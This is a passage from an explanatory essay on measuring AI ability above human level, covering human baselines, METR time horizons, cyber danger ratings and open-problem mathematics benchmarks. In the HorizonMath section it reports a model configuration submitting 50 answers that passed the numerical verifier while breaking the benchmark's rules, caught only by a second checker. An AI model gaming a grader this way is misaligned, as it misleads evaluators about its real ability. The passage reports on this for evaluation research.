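In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to relate the Rosetta scale to human performance by entering groups of people into the data as if they were models, using their scores from published studies.

| Group | Position | Human figures used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
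| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81, between the domain experts and the committee. But the human positions are based on only 14 figures, and several are not ordinary test scores. The experts' 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators, and the 79.6% on PRBench Finance is how often experts agreed with one another. The 35% on FrontierMath is the pooled score of the eight teams at MIT. The two MATH figures come from one doctoral student and one olympiad medallist who were tested on problems of all levels, although the lab used their scores for the hardest level only.

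The top performers' position is especially doubtful because it depends on two scores and is far above every model in the data. The lab forecast that models would reach it by October 2027, with a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which is much too narrow for such an uncertain target. The forecast also seems too late, at least in mathematics. One of the two scores belongs to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models earned a gold-medal score in 2025 and full marks in 2026.

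The human groups came out in the expected order, but only after the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. These were mostly common-sense tests and puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for earlier models. With all 38 included, average people ranked above the skilled generalists and the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, which the fit rated as difficult because early models did badly on them. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests and scored lower.

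The lab then filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, such as how average people would do on the hard tests. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average people, so missing data was part of the problem, but the average people still ranked too high. The sensible order in the table is weak validation, because the lab had kept only benchmarks on which human and machine difficulty seemed to agree.

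### Defining difficulty by human rarity

Another approach is to define an item's level by how few people can solve it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced one such method, ADeLe. ADeLe rates what a question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a written description and examples for every level.

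GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Fifteen models then answered the questions, and each model's ability on a scale was the level at which it had a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reached 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues stress that a model's ability does not depend on which other models took the test, which is an advantage over the ECI.

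The levels are also meant to reflect how many people can answer a question correctly, roughly one in 10ˡ⁻¹ at level l, so about one in 1,000 at level 4. For the five knowledge scales, Zhou and colleagues matched the levels to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and consulted statistics on how many people complete each stage. They then applied the same rule of thumb to the other 13 scales. They did not check the rule by having a sample of people answer the questions.

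Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings in other ways. Five of them rated a sample of questions by hand, and the ratings they agreed on had an average agreement with GPT-4o's of 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The ratings also helped predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, a predictor based on the ratings picked out the solved one about 84% of the time, or 75% on benchmarks it had not seen. These results are good evidence that the ratings are consistent and useful for predicting how models perform, but they don't show that one person in 1,000 can solve a level 4 question.

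Above level 5, the method relies on an assumption, because the best models still often succeed on level 5 questions and the data don't show where their success would fall to 50%. To make the fitted curves fall, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed every model has no chance of success, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. An estimated ability above 5 depends heavily on that point. By the rule of thumb, only one person in 10¹⁹ would be able to solve a level 20 question, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

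A scale based on how few people can solve a question also cannot rank the questions that nobody can solve. With about eight billion people alive, a question that only one of them could solve would be at about level 11. Every harder question has zero solvers, no matter how much harder it is.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to add the missing human data to ADeLe. On their scale, about one person in Bᴸ can solve a level L item, where B may vary by ability. They collected human results from the PISA and TIMSS school tests, two sets of reasoning tests, and a benchmark with human success rates. None of the groups tested represents the world's population, so they asked language models to estimate how that population would do. They gave the models each item, the success rate of the people tested and a description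 of them, and told the models to allow for differences in age, schooling, language and health.

Romero and colleagues checked these estimates on a problem with a known answer. They gave the language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the men or the younger participants, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. On ICAR, one of the reasoning tests, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when the whole sample was assumed to do as well as the subgroup.

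The results were much worse on TIMSS, which covers many countries. The average error was 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. Extrapolating from a few samples to the whole world is probably more like the TIMSS problem, and nobody has tested a random sample of humanity to check the result.

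Even the smaller errors matter for items that few people can solve. If one person in 1,000 can solve an item and the estimate is 3 percentage points too high, the estimated success rate is 3.1% instead of 0.1%. With B equal to 10, the item drops from level 3 to level 1.5, which makes a very hard item look fairly ordinary. The same error would hardly change the level of an item that half of people solve.

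The fitted values of B also differ widely between scales. Romero and colleagues found a B of about 32 for volume (the time a task takes), 5.1 for knowledge, and roughly 1 for comprehension. At face value, level 5 would mean one person in 34 million for volume, one in 3,500 for knowledge, and almost everyone for comprehension. So the original rule of using one base for every scale looks wrong. The new values are also uncertain, because the data contain far more easy items than hard ones. On the scale for understanding other minds, the items rated as harder appeared to be easier, probably because there were so few of them.

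An informal method converts the rarity of a competition result into an IQ. Six pupils represent the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad each year, and about 4.1 million people are born there in a typical year, so a place on the team is roughly a one-in-680,000 achievement. On a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is an IQ of about 170. A model that does as well as the team supposedly has a mathematical IQ of 170.

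The result of the calculation depends on the rules of the contest. Every country can send at most six pupils, so in a country with a tenth as many births, a place on the team would be a one-in-68,000 achievement, and the same performance would convert to an IQ of about 163. The method also assumes that everyone who never entered would have failed, though most of them never trained for olympiad problems. Only the contestants have scores, so any claim about the other millions is extrapolation. Nobody has validated the conversion, and the scale stops at full marks.

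### Do people and machines find the same items hard?

All of these comparisons assume that items fall in roughly the same order of difficulty for people and machines. If they didn't, a model's success on an item that defeats most people would be weak evidence of how it does on items that more people can solve. Romero and colleagues argue that human and machine errors are correlated if researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where a suitable measure predicts the errors of both.

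The correlation is much weaker on typical benchmark questions. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from the responses of 35 models, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. By a related measure, models and human raters would agree on which of two problems was harder about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty for humans with difficulty for models on several datasets and found little or no positive correlation in most of them. It also collected examples of models from several families failing questions that were easy by human measures and correctly answering questions that were hard. The human measures included experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. A question can take many steps and still be easy, so part of the mismatch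 may come from poor estimates of human difficulty.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that questions people struggled with were often trivial for models, even when the models were told to answer like weak students. Models' difficulty estimates agreed more closely with one another than with the difficulty people experienced, and larger models were no better at predicting human difficulty. Adding more models to a scale would therefore measure difficulty for models more precisely, but not necessarily difficulty for people.

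The evidence on both sides may be compatible. Adding two 50-digit numbers is harder than adding two single digits for nearly any person or model, and a wide enough range of items will contain many such pairs. The items in one benchmark are usually much closer in difficulty, so other differences between them matter more. A human-proof benchmark needs a reliable order of difficulty among items that are all very hard, but people solve too few of those items to check the order.

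The order of difficulty also varies somewhat between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. One remedy is to give each person or model several abilities, so that one group can be better at puzzles and another at chemistry. The formula's a(θ − b) then becomes a sum such as a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b. But each extra ability adds numbers to estimate, and the human groups in the Rosetta data have only two to four scores each.

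Even a scale that predicts scores well may not measure the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores often stand in for model size. Large models do better on most tests, so a researcher can extract one dominant factor from the scores and label it "reasoning" without having isolated reasoning. The thesis proposes a statistical model that treats size separately, and its estimates predicted scores on new benchmarks better than those of methods based on scaling laws.

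Individual benchmarks have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues rated the questions in a Chinese civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning, and found that many also required considerable use of other abilities. If a model fails an item that requires both reasoning and specialist knowledge, its total score doesn't show which one it lacked. Several tests of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate strong models from weak ones.

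A builder could test a scale before using it above the human range. They could give the same 500 items to a large group of specialists and to many models, then hide the specialists' results on the hardest 100. Using the specialists' results on the other 400 items and the models' results on all 500, the builder would predict how many specialists solved each of those 100 items. If the predictions were wrong for these items, which some people can solve, there would be no reason to trust them for items that nobody can solve. If they were accurate, it would be reasonable to extend the scale a little further, though the risk of error would grow with distance from the hardest item a person had solved.

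## Using human working time to measure difficulty

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it. This unit is more familiar than an ECI score, since a reader can't tell from a score of 150 what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

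The horizon is not the time the model itself spends working. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From working times to a horizon

METR's original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. METR hired skilled professionals to do the tasks and recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Each model tried each task about eight times.

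A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. If one person finishes in one hour, another in four hours, and a third gives up, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, because the mean leaves out failed attempts.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve for each model:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

This is the formula from item response theory with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length. As before, a sets how steep the curve is. The formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵃ), which is 50% when t equals h.

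For example, a model might solve 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and a = 1 fits these results exactly. Eight hours is four times the horizon, so the curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The model's 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

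A horizon also depends less on the mix of tasks than a plain score does. If METR added a hundred more 30-minute tasks to this example, the model would solve about 80 of them and its total score would rise, but its horizon would still be two hours.

### Whose hours?

How well working time measures difficulty depends on who is timed. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A repair that takes a maintainer 30 minutes could therefore count as 2.5 to 9 hours of work if contractors are timed instead. The models performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

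METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. It adds that the human times are probably longer than an expert would need in their usual job, so readers who picture such an expert will overrate the models.

Ignoring failed human attempts creates an error in the other direction. It makes hard tasks look shorter, because the remaining times come from the people who did best. Apart from the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. People gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* on the site emptysqua.re. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking the failures into account raised models'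 horizons by 28% to 47%.

The professionals succeeded in 51% of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a model at the 50% success threshold may be about as reliable as they were. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who, unlike the models, had a time limit.

Time horizons are better evidence of a trend than of any one model's ability. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

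### Is longer harder?

On average, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. Human time is a weaker guide to whether a model will solve a particular task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but when METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time and another third never. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems quickly finish some work that would take people an extremely long time.

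The same proportional increase in human time can add different amounts of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared human time with difficulty for models using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

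### The end of the task set

By late 2025 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In its announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR explained that it had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. A commenter there noted that the model had solved about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. With so few long tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

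In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This helped only briefly. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

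METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May with a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

The formula shows why such a limit exists. A model that solves 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours if a is 2, 32 hours if a is 1, and 128 hours if a is 0.5. Only results on longer tasks, which the model often fails, can show which horizon is right.

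Broken tasks also distort the estimate more here. If three of the 31 long tasks were impossible, a model that could do all the others would score only 90%. With a = 1 and a typical task length of ten hours, its estimated horizon would be about 93 hours, even though no task in the set was too long for it.

Statistical choices also matter more near the limit. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

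In its latest update, dated 20 November 2026, METR reports that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So METR can still find work that people do better than models, but a program can't easily mark it.

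### The cost of timing people

Extending the scale with measured times would take a great deal of human work. A 200-hour task is five weeks of full-time work. If half of all attempts fail and each failure also takes 200 hours, getting three successful times for one task takes 1,200 hours. Thirty such tasks would take 36,000 hours, which is about 14 times as much as METR's original study and roughly twenty years of work for one person. Many people would also leave before finishing, and those who stayed might differ from those who left.

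Estimating how long a task takes costs much less than paying people to complete it. Even in the original study, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks, and Cotra notes that METR relies on guesses more often for the long ones. If those guesses are all twice the real times, the time horizons of the best models will be overstated by about the same factor. Horizons have recently doubled every four months, so that error would look like four months of progress.

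*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid timing people by predicting a task's human completion time from how well models do on it. It found that horizons were doubling about every six months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. That agreement is encouraging for tasks of ordinary length. For longer tasks, the method assumes that difficulty for models still tracks human time, which is what needs checking. A 200-hour label for such a task would describe how models performed and would not be evidence that anyone could finish it in 200 hours.

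A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may in future be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. Measuring the productivity gain would be enough for many practical purposes, though it would no longer be a comparison in human hours.

METR's scale averages the times of successful human attempts. It can cover tasks that take people a long time, but not human-proof tasks, because nobody can finish those however much they are paid. The upper limit of what METR can measure is therefore not a limit on human ability, and passing it doesn't make a model superhuman.

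### Deciding without an upper limit

Developers have to decide whether a model is dangerous even when their tests can't show the limit of its ability. One solution is to define the danger without reference to human scores. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

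Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level. SecurityWeek reported that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, and that it found two previously unknown flaws in a separate evaluation. The rating required OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

Models still scored below the maximum on some harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. This is some evidence that the model lacks the most extreme abilities, but not proof, since a model may fail because of its harness rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's rule is sensible when a mistake could do great harm, although "cannot rule out" is such an easy standard to meet that it could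 also lead a company to restrict a model that is not dangerous.

Once OpenAI assumes that a model may be dangerous, it needs to know how well the safeguards work, and it can still measure that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it did not refuse matter more if the model is more capable.

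Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

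The interval includes values above and below the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic probably already had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

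Measuring a rate of progress does not require a human baseline, but it does require a scale with equal steps. METR's estimate relied partly on the ECI, whose steps are equal only by choice of formula. If the rate in ECI points doubles, the rate of progress may therefore not have doubled.

### A network that nobody had planned to be broken

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, faced the same difficulty with Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one has no deliberately planted weak path for models to find.

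Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives no human time or success rate to compare with these results. The five months are how long people took to build the network, so they can't be compared with the model's fastest break-in, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An expert team might have needed a day or a month to break in, or might have failed, so the result is not evidence that the model is better than such a team.

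AISI didn't need that comparison to conclude that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Twelve successes in twelve runs make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is below 78%, by the same calculation used when everyone tested fails an item. The results support the rating but don't prove it, because they come from one network, and OpenAI's definition refers to many real systems or to new attacks on hardened targets. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and according to its announcement, the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

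Success on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the two newer models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

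## Using unsolved problems as test items

Mathematical research has many unsolved problems that can serve as test items. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published, and a correct solution adds to human knowledge even if the test is poor. Mathematicians may also have worked on a problem for decades, which gives the benchmark's builder a record of failed attempts that would cost far too much to commission.

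Epoch AI tried to quantify that record for its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. The mathematicians who proposed the first problems estimated how many people had seriously tried each one, and their estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. They also guessed how long the person best placed to solve each problem would have to work on it full time to have an even chance of success. These guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though the mathematicians warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

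If four mathematicians have tried a problem and failed, as many as 53% of similar mathematicians might still be able to solve it. After 100 failures, the limit is 3%. These limits assume that the attempts are independent, but people in the same field share methods and often the same mistaken beliefs. Most attempts on the unit distance conjecture, for example, were attempts to prove it, which were bound to fail because the conjecture is false.

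People score zero on a test of open problems because the builder includes only problems that nobody has solved. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems and solve 60 of them, and a builder makes a test from the other 40. A model that solves four of the 40 has done something no person had done, but it may still be a much worse mathematician than the people who solved the 60. A fairer comparison would count the problems that people and models each solve after the builder closes the list.

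### Checking an answer that nobody has

FrontierMath: Open Problems began with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026. Working mathematicians propose them, and a board of three other mathematicians reviews the proposals. Each problem must have remained unsolved after serious attempts, and a program must be able to check a proposed solution.

One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, too many to try. But a laptop can check a finished grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, so a benchmark builder can write the verifier without having a solution.

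Some of the verifiers can provide evidence that a solution is correct but can't prove it. If a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, no program can test every case. The verifier instead runs the model's algorithm on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction and a brute-force search would take too long.

Each problem also has a notability tier, which Epoch AI sets before anyone has solved it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives the criteria.

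| Tier | What a problem needs |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | Someone posed it at least ten years ago, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this standard, but few people outside the subfield would notice |
| Major Advance | The typical person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution |
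| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be among the year's best results in all of mathematics |

The tiers rate how much mathematicians would care about a solution, not how difficult it is to find. They are useful mainly because Epoch AI publishes them in advance, which makes it hard to play down a problem's importance after a machine has solved it.

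Epoch AI retires a problem once anyone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. The list keeps changing, so Epoch AI reports which problems AI has solved and how notable they were, not percentage scores.

A percentage would also be hard to interpret because some of the problems probably have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties but not that no such object exists. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which is impossible if the conjecture is true. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 5 to 20 of the 50 problems (10% to 40%) are unsolvable in the required form. A computer search can show that a river-crossing puzzle is impossible, but nobody knows how to identify these unsolvable problems in advance.

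Verifiers can also be faulty. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one (whether passing the string through itself once can untie it). Epoch AI had used this problem as its example of a breakthrough when it announced the benchmark.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems that reports scores as percentages. Ten of the problems already have solutions and serve as a calibration set. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 13 problems, or 11.5%. Wang and colleagues set the human baseline at the ten solved problems, or 8.8%, so the model appears to be slightly ahead of people. The percentage doesn't show that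 the model solved only seven of those ten, along with six problems that nobody had solved.

Many HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only compute approximately. The verifier usually accepts a formula if it matches the number to 20 digits. A wrong formula would rarely match that many digits by luck, but code that only approximates the number could also pass, so a second language model checks for forbidden operations. One configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules, so the scores would have been far too high without the second check.

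### Which problems have been solved

The first problem solved on Epoch AI's list was a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had rated it Moderately Interesting, and the two had tried several times to prove it without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with using GPT-5.4 Pro to get the first solution. Epoch AI then found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time. Solving it first was therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro was better at mathematics than the other two models.

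In August 2026 people and AI together solved a more important problem, which Epoch AI had listed as a Major Advance. The task was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M₂₃. One of the authors said that "it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI at first recorded the problem as solved by humans. A day later it provisionally recorded the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people as well as Claude.

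In September Epoch AI added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone. The change is sensible because joint results previously had to go under one of the other two labels.

Epoch AI also removed one problem in March and another in July because it decided they were not notable enough. Its notice about the first refers readers to an AI-generated solution. Removing weak problems keeps the standard high, but if builders tend to notice that a problem is unimportant only after an AI has solved it, the list will understate what AI has done.

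### Successes without failures

Most famous AI results in mathematics came from companies that chose the problems, ran their models and announced what worked, rather than from benchmarks. Tao (2026) criticises this kind of evidence in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

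In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be a 50% success rate at a total cost of at most about $40,000, while ten from 2,000 attempts would be a 0.5% success rate at a cost of up to $4 million. The proofs would be equally correct in both cases, but the estimated chance of solving the next problem would be very different.

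On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of those tried. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

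These figures answer Tao's complaints about failures and, in part, about cost. It is still unclear how much people helped, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues also infer that the most striking result took far more than three hours. That result is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

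### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to test models on important open problems under fixed conditions. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In August 2026 the site listed 652 that were still open. Bloom chose 68 conjectures he thought were especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

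Bloom admits that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, and one new idea might solve several of them. Three of the conjectures give different answers (5, 6 and 7) to the same problem about colouring the plane, so proving one would disprove the other two.

A model must submit its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model may prove or disprove the conjecture, so false conjectures can still be test items. Lean also allows general statements, which an ordinary verifier often can't check because there is no object to test. In one problem, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite graph existed. The model proved that it doesn't, and a program that only checks examples could not have confirmed that result.

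Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gives each model one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The model has programming tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human help. Of the five models tested, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, resolved none.

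Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures.

| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the numbers in a set be if all its subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if it is very nearly two-colourable? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
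| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Must a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates are possible when a graph must avoid a smaller one? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Continuing this pattern to n members makes the largest number 2ⁿ⁻¹, half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

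A company could have truthfully announced that its model had solved five important Erdős problems without mentioning that the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, or that another 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. Astra's controlled run solved two problems in 68 attempts at $300 each, for a total of roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

A fixed set of problems therefore answers most of Tao's criticisms. Epoch AI reports the failures and the budget, and nobody helps the model. It also gives different models the same problems, which companies rarely do in their announcements. Astra solved problems 74 and 126, while the other four models failed both. A difference of two problems is small, but it is more convincing because Astra solved both every time it tried.

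Overlap with earlier work is harder to deal with. The problems were open, so there was no known complete solution for a model to copy, but a model may still solve a problem by combining results from papers it has read. Adamczewski and Bloom note that experts need time to tell an important new idea from a repackaging of old ones. People also do much of their research by combining known results, so this would not disqualify a solution.

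According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter test in which a theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. Mathematicians have already proved the conjecture, so success would not advance mathematics, but it would show that the machine could find the necessary ideas itself.

### What Lean adds and what it costs

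Requiring Lean proofs removes most doubts about whether answers are marked correctly. The checker compares the submitted statement with Epoch AI's own copy, allows only the standard axioms and replays every step. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement doesn't match the problem the mathematicians had in mind.

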